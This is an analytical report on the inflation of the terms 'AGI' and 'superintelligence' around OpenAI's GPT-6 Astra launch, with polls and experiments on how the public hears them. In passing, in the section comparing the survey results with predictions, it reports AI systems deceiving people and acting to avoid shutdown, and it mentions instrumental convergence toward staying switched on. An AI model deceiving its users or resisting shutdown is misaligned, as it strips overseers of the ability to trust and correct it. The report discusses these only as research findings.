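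The retreat did not last. In April 2026 Brockman said of text-based models that "it is going to go to AGI", in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. OpenAI also renamed its product organisation "AGI Deployment", according to the news site gentic.news. This is a clear case of a capability term being applied to something ordinary, since the organisation's job was to ship products to customers, and Altman, the company's chief executive, had recently said the term wasn't useful. In July *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, by the journalist 龙, reported Altman's view that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6, then OpenAI's leading model, was near the threshold.

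### September 2026

Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Sam Altman discussed AGI in an interview with the Sources podcast, published as *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* quotes him calling AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", and saying that declaring it would have no significance. He also said that it was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and that many people would conclude that current models qualified. He added that people inside OpenAI talk much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence" than about whether they have reached AGI.

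Brockman took a different line at the launch press briefing, which he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said that if people looked back in a few years for the moment somebody created AGI, "I think it might be about this model", and left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. His most direct statement, quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026), was "For me personally, I do think we're there."

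A reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reproduces an account of his reply from the technology site The New Stack. Brockman first said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, then that it was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He had earlier called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

In a long interview from the same week, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said OpenAI once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". The threshold might fall at the previous model, at Astra or at the next one, he said, "but somewhere in there, I think we're going to cross most people's AGI threshold". That is a good deal weaker than "we're there", because it is partly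 a forecast, concerns what most people would accept as AGI, and leaves open which model will qualify. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) opens with the flat statement that OpenAI's president says AGI has arrived, which is what most people who saw the news will have read.

At the briefing, "the AGI era" closed a product launch, but in the Stratechery interview Brockman used it to introduce a point about risk. When the interviewer asked whether AI that needs fewer and fewer rules must eventually become uncontrollable, he said that this was the core of the new phase, and that safety, security and alignment were becoming almost the bottleneck to development. Earlier in the interview, explaining why OpenAI was merging its consumer and business products, he said "We want to build one AGI, one system, one unified stack", where AGI is more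 or less the name of a product line.

OpenAI was more careful in writing. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and uses "AGI" only in the name of a benchmark, ARC-AGI. When the Stratechery interviewer remarked on how matter-of-fact the announcement was, Brockman replied that the team spends a lot of time on how it presents its work, so the omission is probably deliberate. The AGI claim got headlines as a personal opinion given at a briefing, but the company has not put it in a document that a customer or a court could hold it to.

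Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted on X that weekend that "AGI has arrived". *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"* (Duprey, 2026) notes that he was responding to OpenAI having trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. OpenAI used more than 100,000 of them, with 400,000 more to come, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026). The post was his second such declaration of the year, as TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out. The first time, he had cited the popularity of AI agents. If AGI had already arrived by then, it could not also arrive with Astra, so either at least one of the announcements was wrong or he was using the term for different things. Astra's test results are much better evidence than either announcement. Nvidia sells more chips if customers believe Huang, which is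 a good reason to give his declarations very little weight.

### Comparing Astra with the proposed tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, a scholarly body with its own conference and journal, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It notes that neither Huang nor Brockman specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no test for AGI is generally accepted. It also compares Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades.

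Proposed tests for AGI include Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to produce something its designers cannot explain. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. The society counts the imitation game as passed based on evidence from earlier GPT models, while Astra has not been directly evaluated on other proposed dimensions of intelligence. A system without a body can't take the coffee test, so the result depends a lot on whether AGI has to include robotics.

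The strongest single result is on ARC-AGI-3, the test that uses unfamiliar games. Astra scored 99.9%, against 7.8% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra got that score with connecting software that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. It scored 62.7% with the standard software that ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the test, uses to connect every company's models to the games. Both scores are above the 48% that TechRepublic gives for the average human tester, so the dispute over the software doesn't affect whether Astra beat that average.

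Nvidia got 100% on the same test by giving an older model, Claude Opus 5, memory and other tools. That model scores about 30% alone, so a high score does not necessarily reflect the model's own ability. If a perfect score were enough for AGI, Nvidia's system would also qualify. ARC Prize described Astra as meaningful progress towards generalisation but said it was not calling the model AGI. Huxiu adds that the symbols Astra invents while solving one game do not carry over to the next, and many people consider cumulative learning a large part of general intelligence.

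OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of the AGI statements. The AGI Society points out that an internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, which Astra then formalised and verified. The result therefore shows what OpenAI's systems can do together, and is weaker evidence about Astra alone. Someone who says that "AI" has reached AGI may be combining the abilities of several systems, but the definitions of AGI describe a single system.

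### Astra against the Charter

Brockman did not appeal to the Charter, but its definition is the natural baseline for a fixed-definition test because OpenAI wrote it before the dispute. It requires a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

Astra does well on autonomy. It can work for days on end, and it can operate ordinary software by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. According to Fortune (2026), Brockman thinks the ability to operate software could mark the start of the AGI era, because it removes a practical limit. Until recently, a developer had to write a connector for each program an AI was to use, and programs without a suitable interface were out of reach. Astra can lay out a circuit board in engineering software or draft a tax return without a connector.

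Whether Astra outperforms humans is harder to judge. On the launch page, it completes 59.3% of Agents' Last Exam, a test of computer use, and 41.4% of AutomationBench, a test of professional work, compared with 53.6% and 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither result comes with a human score. A person with the same time and tools might complete 30% of AutomationBench, in which case Astra meets the Charter's standard, or 90%, in which case it does not.

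In OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, professionals from 44 occupations compare AI and human work on the same task without knowing which is which. TechRepublic noticed that GDPval was missing from the Astra launch, and calls this odd for a company that defines AGI by economic work. The omission isn't evidence that Astra did badly. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2, a much weaker model, had matched or beaten the professionals in about 71% of comparisons, so there may have been little room left to show improvement. But GDPval tasks are well specified and end in a document or a spreadsheet, so they leave out much of the difficulty of a job, which is working out what the task is.

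The Charter also does not specify whether to measure "most economically valuable work" by jobs or by tasks. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that 37% of American jobs, accounting for 46% of wages, can be done entirely from home. An AI that outperformed people at all of those jobs and at nothing else would fall just short of "most" by wages. Counting tasks instead of jobs would probably put it above half, because nurses, builders and shop managers also spend part of their day on work that a computer could do.

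Rebecca Johnson, who researches AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects that "economically valuable" is a value judgement, because what counts depends on labour markets, wages and regulation. The phrase also makes the threshold move. When AI does a kind of work cheaply, the price of that work falls and it becomes a smaller part of the economy, so the remaining valuable work is increasingly what AI cannot do. An AI could keep improving and never reach "most" unless somebody fixes the list of work at a particular date.

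Another piece of evidence is a shop in San Francisco that an AI system ran on its own. Huxiu reports that the shop lost about $62,000 in its first four months, after the system fell behind with the rent and granted staff leave without question. Many human shopkeepers also lose money in their first four months, so the loss is weak evidence, but a competent manager would not have made those mistakes.

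The published evidence did not show that Astra met the Charter's definition of AGI in September 2026. Astra is much closer to meeting it than anything that existed when OpenAI wrote the Charter, and on a generous reading of "work" it might pass. If Brockman meant "AGI" in that sense, the word is only mildly inflated. Elsewhere OpenAI describes AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", which Johnson finds no easier to measure. With two definitions, a company can use whichever its latest model comes closer to meeting.

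The claim that Astra in particular crossed a threshold is also weakened by the fact that it did not lead on every measure. According to the launch page, Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.9 and a rival, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, scored 65.7. Astra did make large gains in unfamiliar games and computer use, but they barely showed in the general index. If Astra's overall ability makes it AGI, then Claude Fable 5.1 was AGI too, and GPT-5.6 Sol very nearly was.

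### "Medical superintelligence"

Microsoft has used the term "medical superintelligence" for its work on diagnosis since June 2025. In October 2026 it published a study in *Science*, which Microsoft AI described in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests instead of choosing from a list of answers. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

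In results Microsoft released in June 2025, physicians who could not look anything up got about 20% of the journal cases right, and critics said no real doctor works like that. The new comparison is fairer because the physicians had access to reference materials, and the AI's success rate is still more than twice theirs. The emergency cases also address the criticism that the journal's cases are famous puzzles a generalist rarely meets.

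The system is clearly better than generalist physicians at simulated diagnosis. But superintelligence, even in one field, should mean greatly exceeding the best people in it, and for a rare kidney disease those are kidney specialists, whom the study did not test. Diagnosis is also only one part of medicine. A doctor examines the patient, decides with them whether a treatment is worth its side effects, and notices when they leave something out, whereas a simulated patient answers the questions it gets. If the term means "superhuman at all of medicine", this system doesn't qualify. "Superhuman diagnostician" would be close to accurate if the comparison is with generalists.

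Microsoft has mostly presented medical superintelligence as something it is working towards, and the titles of its announcements refer to a "path" and to "building". That makes the literal claim defensible in the same way as the name of Meta's laboratory. But Suleyman's 2025 essay describes the goal as expert-level performance across the full range of diagnostics, together with planning and prediction in clinics. Expert level is the level of a good specialist, so calling this superintelligence lowers the standard before anything is built. The technology may well exceed Microsoft's definition while still falling short of the older one.

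Like Meta's recipe planner, a system that finds rare diseases is an appealing first example of superintelligence, and the study gives no reason to fear it.

### Is AGI a marketing term?

Like Altman, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote the 2025 book *The AI Con*, call AGI a marketing term. So does the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that is critical of the industry's power. These critics mean that companies use an undefined goal to attract money and to excuse harm that their products do now. Altman means that the threshold is uninteresting because progress is continuous. He would rather talk about superintelligence, a term that has the same problem and in which he has a commercial interest.

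Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, agreed with Altman's description but said that the term was "not so meaningless to OpenAI", which needs to achieve AGI to keep raising money. OpenAI was valued at more than $852 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong motive to declare success. But that motive was also present in January 2025, when Altman denied having built AGI, so money cannot explain the whole change. In the meantime, the contract with Microsoft had ended and the models had become far more capable. All of these changes happened within about twenty months, and the statements alone cannot show which mattered most.

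The opposite view is older than the September statements. In October 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, two AI researchers with long careers at Google, argued in the magazine *Noema* that AGI was already here. They thought large language models were general because they could discuss almost any topic, perform many kinds of task, handle images as well as text, work in many languages and learn new tasks from instructions. The models had many flaws, but so did ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer, and they expected later generations to regard the models of 2023 as the first AGI.

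If they are right, companies reached AGI years before they were willing to announce it, and Brockman's statement came late. Their claim fits Wang and Goertzel's definition well, but not the Charter's or Gubrud's. It also makes the word harder to use in warnings. If the chatbots of 2023 were AGI, then AGI has existed for three years without a catastrophe, and a listener could reasonably take that as reassurance about AGI in general, including far more capable systems.

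Johnson takes a third position, that Astra has not achieved AGI "because there is no sufficiently stable definition" to judge it by. But without a stable definition, her denial is as unsupported as the claim. Her better objection is that a high score on a benchmark shows ability on that benchmark, and that Brockman moved too quickly from particular tests to a new era. Walsh's standard can at least be checked. He said he would eat his hat if there were no trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right that there are some, but most definitions of AGI allow for silly weaknesses, which people have too.

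A company can use "AGI" to market its systems and still be using the term accurately, just as a car advertised as fast may be fast. But buyers can time a car, while a claim of AGI is harder to check because the term's meaning, as Musser describes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, slipped once it left the technical literature. Calling "AGI" a marketing term explains why companies use it, but leaves open whether their systems meet any particular definition.

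Siegler thinks the declaration was careless for another reason. Every headline would be "Welcome to the AGI era", he wrote, which makes it sound as though the world is about to change overnight. When it doesn't, he expects people who already resent AI to resent it more. This and Brockman's remark that OpenAI's models are about to cross "most people's AGI threshold" are both predictions about the public, but neither man offered evidence of what most people think "AGI" means.

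## Surveys and experiments on how the public hears the terms

Most people may not know the term AGI well enough to have the "AGI threshold" that Greg Brockman expects OpenAI's models to cross. In late 2024 the blogger nablatheta asked 38 people at NeurIPS, the biggest conference of AI researchers, what AGI stands for, and 63% knew (*My hobby*). A few guessed "artificial generative intelligence", and someone guessed "Amazon general intelligence". With so small a sample, the true share at the conference could be anywhere from just under half to just over three quarters, and knowing what the letters stand for doesn't show that someone understands the term. AI researchers are also among the people most likely to know it. Early answers from passers-by elsewhere suggested that the share among the general public "would round down to 0%".

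When nablatheta paid a polling service to survey Americans, the questions described superhuman AI instead of naming it. Most pollsters who ask about superintelligence similarly include a definition. Their results show what people think of the thing defined, but not what they would have understood from the word alone, which is what term inflation would change.

### How many people have heard the words

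The large surveys of public awareness ask about "AI". *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,119 adults who answered the Pew Research Center's questions between 17 and 23 February 2026. Of these, 48% said they had heard or read "a lot" about AI, up from 26% in 2022. The figure was 47% in 2025, but Pew dropped a short preamble from the question in 2026, so the last two years are not strictly comparable.

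Other pollsters get nearly the same number with different questions. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 45% of 1,330 adults surveyed in February and March 2026 said they had "heard, read, or seen" either "a great deal" (27%) or "a lot" (18%) about AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) first told people that AI is "technology that enables computers to complete tasks that humans typically do", and then asked how much they felt they knew about it. In March 2026, 45% answered "a great deal" or "a good amount", about the same as the 47% a year earlier, despite the technology's rapid progress over that year.

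None of these questions mentions AGI or superintelligence. The nearest baseline is a May 2024 poll. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) found that 44% of Americans did not know that leading AI labs were trying to create a superintelligence, and that 23% thought trying was a good idea. Meta named a division after that goal a year later. Asking the same question now would show whether the branding has made more people aware of what the companies want to build, which is the best argument for using the word loosely.

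Pew did ask one open question about meaning, though again about "AI": "What technology comes to mind when you first think of AI?" About three in ten people mentioned chatbots, in general or by brand. Only 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, such as *The Terminator*. Another 7% mentioned images and videos, and 4% gave a negative opinion instead of a technology.

Many people therefore get their first idea of AI from products now on sale, and far fewer get it from films. Someone who hears "superintelligence" for the first time and guesses that it means a stronger form of AI would probably picture a very good chatbot. This fits the prediction about listeners who learn a word from products, but does not test it. A chatbot is also not necessarily a mild example any more, because a person whose chatbot does in an afternoon what used to take a colleague a week may find it quite easy to imagine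 something dangerous.

### The poll behind the October 2025 statement

The Statement on Superintelligence asked for a ban until there was scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in", as quoted in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. At the same time, the Future of Life Institute released a poll measuring how far the public was "bought in".

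The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for its report *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The questions asked about "Expert-level AI" and "Superhuman AI", with a description of each, and did not rely on the word "superintelligence". Superhuman AI meant systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The firm's examples included planning that could outmanoeuvre human organisations in a military campaign, and systems that design better AI systems. It also told people that Meta and OpenAI intended to build this, that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that critics warned of extreme risks while supporters promised enormous benefits.

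That is more a briefing than a definition. Anyone who had first pictured a shopping assistant had stopped doing so by the time the questions began.

In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 30% of the people who read a description of Superhuman AI said it should never be developed, and another 34% said developers should first have to show it was safe and controllable. For Expert-level AI, the figures were 17% and 40%. The two descriptions also differed in tone, with critics warning of "significant" risks from Expert-level AI and "extreme" risks from Superhuman AI. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap between the 64% and 57% totals comes from reactions to the capability and how much from reactions to the adjective.

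People rated six possible harms from Superhuman AI as reasons not to develop it. The share calling each a good reason ranged only from 61%, for "transformation of human society and values," to 66%, for "potential extinction of humanity." It seems unlikely that most people think these harms are about equally bad. More likely, many respondents had already formed a general attitude and applied it to all six. Some may also have misread the scale, since 23% called extinction a *bad* reason not to develop the technology, and a person in a hurry could easily have meant that extinction is bad.

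The announcement of the statement then reworded the results. Hardin reported the 64% as a view about "superintelligence" and quoted the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Swapping the term did little harm, because the description of Superhuman AI is at least as demanding as the statement's own definition of superintelligence. The 95% claim departs further from the results, because it counts everyone except the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible". That includes about 11% who were happy for companies to develop Superhuman AI through normal business processes, and another 16% whom Bryson Gillette classed as ambiguous. The poll recorded no objection to a race from either group.

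### How much depends on the question

More polls have since asked about similar systems. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a second Bryson Gillette poll. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, covers a Data for Progress poll about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation.

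| Where the result appears | Sample and date | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 adults, September–October 2025 | "Superhuman AI", with a long description | 64%: never, or not until safe |
| nablatheta | Americans on a commercial polling service | Building superintelligent AI | 6% good idea, 75% bad idea |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | Not building "smarter-than-human AI" until companies show they can control it | 82% agree |
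| Common Dreams | Over 1,300 likely voters, September 2026 | A pause on advanced AI together with a permanent ban on superintelligent programs | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Mousicos | 1,000 registered voters, September 2026 | Companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything" | 58% oppose |

The 58% and 82% in this table are poor evidence that "superintelligent" worries people less than "smarter-than-human." The 82% agreed with a statement that set a condition most people would find reasonable, and they were not offered an opposing view. The 58% opposed building the technology at all. The fall from 64% to 58% between Bryson Gillette's two polls is also poor evidence that opinion softened over a year. The later poll covered registered voters instead of all adults, offered different answers and used a looser definition, which required AI to be smarter than humans at nearly everything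 rather than to significantly exceed the best of them.

The June 2026 poll shows how big these other effects are. The institute asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. When people had to choose between mandatory safety standards and a ban on systems more powerful than today's, 66% chose standards and 21% chose the ban. In the Data for Progress poll, 68% supported a pause and a ban, and most of the difference probably comes from whether the pollster offered a middle option. The institute also asked two questions about banning a local data centre, changing only the alternative to the ban. Support for the ban was 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, and 38% when it was one with mandatory safeguards.

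Changing the alternative moved opinion by 19 points while the policy stayed the same. Any effect of the term is probably smaller, and a comparison of two polls that differ in five ways cannot detect it. Most of these pollsters or their sponsors wanted a particular answer, although their results agree fairly well with those of pollsters who did not.

Americans also worry about AI when nobody uses a capability term. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, in which 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. This is evidence against the strongest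 version of the worry about inflation, because people could still understand a warning that AI might get out of control even if companies made the word "superintelligence" meaningless.

Even plain phrases can be ambiguous. "AI under human control" could mean preventing a runaway superintelligence, or having a person check the decision when software turns down a loan. People who agree with the phrase may want quite different things from the government.

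Pollsters who survey experts also define their terms, sometimes in unusual ways. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and told them that AGI meant systems "better at STEM research than the best human scientists". This definition sets a much higher bar for science than OpenAI's Charter does, but no bar outside it, so an AI could meet it without being able to do most jobs. An expert could consistently think that AGI is decades away by Field's definition and has already arrived by Wang and Goertzel's. Only 21% of Field's experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on.

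### Experiments that change only the word

To measure a term's effect, researchers have to give similar groups of people the same message with different terms. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment comparing "AGI", "superintelligence" and "advanced AI" in a warning about risk. A few similar experiments exist, but their results conflict.

In a survey of 2,000 Americans, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, presented the statement that AI, robots, or AI and robots together need careful management, varying the term between respondents. The term made no difference to their answers, even when the researchers took account of people who said they did not know.

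One reason to discount this result is that it's hard to disagree with careful management. More than four fifths of the sample agreed, so changing the term could not have raised the figure much. "AI" and "robots" also name kinds of thing without indicating how capable they are, which is the main purpose of a capability term.

Langer and colleagues (2022), in *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*, tested whether laypeople see a system that makes or supports decisions about people differently depending on what it is called. Writers use all three names in the title for such systems, along with several others. In two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, the name affected what people thought the system was like, such as how complex it was, and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it.

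The two results are compatible if a name changes beliefs about a system, which Langer and colleagues measured, more readily than it changes opinions about policy, which GovAI measured. In that case, calling an assistant "superintelligent" would make customers think it more able without necessarily making them want to regulate it. But this is a guess from two studies that differ in other ways, and changing "computer program" to "AI" is a different step from changing "AI" to "superintelligence".

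Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether existential-risk warnings draw attention away from harms such as biased decisions and misinformation, as critics often argue. In three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants, some people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms. In every condition, people were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks.

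This finding counts against the objection that time spent on alarm about superintelligence is taken from present problems. The paper appeared in April 2025, two months before Meta named its superintelligence lab, so participants responded to the catastrophic headlines before companies had made much commercial use of the word. If researchers showed the same headlines to a new sample today and found a smaller effect, that would be some evidence that people had become harder to warn. It would not identify the cause, since people have also lived through another year and a half without an AI catastrophe.

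### False alarms and weather warnings

In theory, people who notice that AI capability terms are inflated will discount warnings, including good ones. Psychologists have long called this the cry-wolf effect. Weather forecasting is the best place to look for it because forecasters issue many warnings and everyone soon finds out whether they were right.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, asked participants to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, and failing to salt before a freeze brought a large penalty. Participants saw a forecast of the overnight low and advice on whether to salt. The researchers randomly assigned them to groups that received more or fewer false alarms, meaning advice to salt on nights when the roads did not freeze.

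People who got more false alarms trusted the advice less, followed it less and made worse decisions. The effect was modest, since slightly lowering the false-alarm rate made no significant difference to compliance or the quality of decisions. Telling people the probability of freezing improved both.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes in areas with different records of false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. False alarms were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the areas may explain part of this association. Still, a small change in how seriously people take a warning can matter a great deal when the warning is right.

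In the road-salting game, a slight change in false alarms had little effect, but that is not very reassuring about "superintelligence". The change in the illustrative calculation about labels was much larger, with the share of labelled systems without the dangerous capability rising from about 52% to 97%.

Other differences also make the weather findings less applicable to AI terms. Players in LeClerc and Joslyn's game found out the next morning whether the advice had been right, but people who hear warnings about AI mostly don't. Calling an assistant superintelligent is also not a warning to take precautions. A dated warning that passes without incident would be closer to a false alarm. In both weather studies, people became sceptical of the forecasters who had given the false alarms. The worry about capability terms is that Meta's advertising will make people sceptical of someone else,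 such as a researcher who uses "superintelligent" strictly. Neither study tests whether distrust spreads in that way.

*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor et al., 2015) found that Americans disagree widely about what a false alarm is, and that their impressions of how often their county had false alarms did not track the actual rate. Yet people in counties with a higher actual rate were less likely to take protective action. Experiments on AI should take this into account, because if people can become harder to warn without noticing, it is not enough to ask them in a poll whether they still take warnings seriously.

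### The results against the predictions

In theory, listeners who don't notice that a term's meaning has changed will think products have abilities they lack. Support for this mechanism comes from Langer and colleagues' studies, which found that a name alone can change what people think a system is like. Evidence on what Americans believe fits the prediction less well. Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll included a quiz on what AI could already do. Many people knew that it could recommend products and translate correctly, and that it could not run a successful company. Just under half correctly assessed its ability to deceive people, and fewer knew that it could act to avoid being shut down. The public therefore underestimated the abilities that warnings are mainly about.

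That fits the rival explanation better than a simple story about inflation. If AI systems can now do part of what the old terms implied, a listener who is unimpressed by the word "superintelligence" may have failed to keep up with the technology rather than recognized exaggerated marketing.

People who did well on the quiz were more cautious. 72% of high scorers did not want Superhuman AI developed under current conditions, compared with 49% of low scorers, and 79% of high scorers saw extinction as a reason not to develop it, compared with 48% of low scorers. But people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were among the most likely to support unrestricted development, at 46%. Perhaps enthusiasts overrate their knowledge. Low scorers may also include people who clicked through the survey without reading it, which would push the group's answers towards the middle and exaggerate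 the gap.

There is no direct evidence that listeners notice the change and start to doubt warnings. If inflation had already done serious damage, we would expect concern to be fading, but the polls of September 2026 don't show that. When nablatheta gave people a description of superhuman AI in mid-2025, 25% thought it would ever be possible, and about half a year later 35% did. The post gives no sample size, so this is only weak evidence against growing disbelief. AI systems also became much more capable over the same period, so concern could be rising because of the technology while the word itself loses force, and a poll would show only the combined effect.

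Nobody has tested the prediction that people who learned the word from products would worry more after reading a strict definition. A pollster could easily do so by asking half the sample whether companies should build "superintelligent AI" and asking the other half the same question with a definition attached. With 2,000 people, the size of Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll, a difference of about six percentage points would be detectable. If the pollster asked for a probability of disaster between 0 and 100, the same split would test the prediction about mixed audiences, because answers should be less spread out in the half that saw the definition. The definition should contain only the standard the system has to meet. If it also included military campaigns and warnings from critics, the pollster couldn't tell whether people had understood the word better or had simply read something frightening.

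### An experiment that would settle it

The split question would show whether people misunderstand the word, but not whether companies cause the misunderstanding. Testing that would require exposing people to commercial use of a term and then measuring how they respond to a warning, and no published experiment seems to have done so. The nearest model is the set of experiments by Dakin and colleagues on workplace bullying and trauma, in which mild examples made a harm seem less serious, but they did not include a warning.

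Some recent studies use methods that could help test how the public hears capability terms. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) surveyed people on their attitudes to AI before and after they read a randomly assigned briefing packet. Four groups read about either language models or recommendation systems, in language that did or did not make them sound human, and a fifth read articles about severe, large-scale risks. Surveying each person twice removes much of the noise from people's very different starting views, and random assignment matters as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience before and after a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Such a survey can show that people changed their minds during the event, but the audience had chosen to come, and any change could be due to the speaker, the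 arguments, the vocabulary or the audience's questions.

The missing experiment would have two stages. In the first, participants would read an advertisement for an assistant that plans meals and orders groceries. Half would see the product called "personal superintelligence", and half would see the same advertisement with "personal assistant" instead. They would then rate what the product can do, to test whether the label alone makes people overestimate it.

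About a week later, participants read a warning from a researcher who has no connection with the company. The delay is included because people do not normally see an advertisement and an open letter together. The warning comes in three versions. The first says that superintelligence could escape human control and leaves the word undefined, the second adds a strict definition, and the third replaces the word with the content of that definition. The two advertisements and three warnings make six groups, and comparing the groups' results would distinguish between the errors.

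| The "superintelligence" advertisement weakens... | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the warning with the undefined word | People now think the word means something mild |
| Both warnings that contain the word | People distrust the word, even from a careful speaker |
| All three warnings | People distrust talk about AI in general |
| None of them | Commercial use does no harm, at least after one advertisement |

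The study should ask participants an open question, "What is this person worried about?" Coders who do not know which advertisement each participant saw would then judge how capable a system the answer describes. Participants would also estimate the probability of serious harm, rate their trust in the researcher and say whether they support a specific policy. The tornado research suggests that people may not notice their own scepticism, so the study should also measure behaviour, for example by letting participants donate part of their payment to a group that works on the problem.

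The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that about 60% of people normally support the policy after reading a warning, and that the advertisement lowers that support by five points after the undefined warning and not at all after the defined one. An experiment with the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference between those two effects would need roughly 3,000 people per group, or 18,000 in all, more than took part in Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments combined. If the difference were ten points, about 4,500 people in all would be enough. Measuring support on a 0-to-100 scale before and after would reduce the number further.

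A single advertisement is also little exposure compared with years of launches and headlines, and by late 2026 many participants will already have heard "superintelligence" from companies or from people warning about it. If companies have changed the word's meaning for everyone, the comparison group has been exposed too, and the experiment could find no difference for that reason. Researchers could address this by running a parallel version with an invented term. They could teach every participant its strict meaning, show half of them several weeks of advertisements that use it loosely, and then deliver the warning.

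## The terms in hearings, bills and official reports

A legislator who wants to ban superintelligence has to define it, whereas someone can answer a pollster's question about it without deciding what it is. Bills therefore show quite directly what the people trying to regulate AI think the word covers. They are better evidence about their sponsors than about Congress, because a single member can introduce one. Lawyers often choose the wording, so an odd definition may reflect a drafter's caution more than a senator's beliefs.

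### What senators assumed in 2023 and 2024

In hearings, senators speak more loosely. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024, on subjects from general rules for AI to journalism and election deepfakes. Twenty-one people testified for a total of 15 hours. Leach classified the witnesses by affiliation, marked passages of one to six lines in the testimony, and grouped the passages by the understanding of AI that speakers shared.

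Leach found three such understandings: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop its development, and American companies must lead it to protect American values. Industry witnesses presented these ideas and senators adopted them, often without the qualifications. Sam Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help with problems such as curing cancer, but that its current systems could not. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, included curing cancer in a list of AI's "enormously productive uses".

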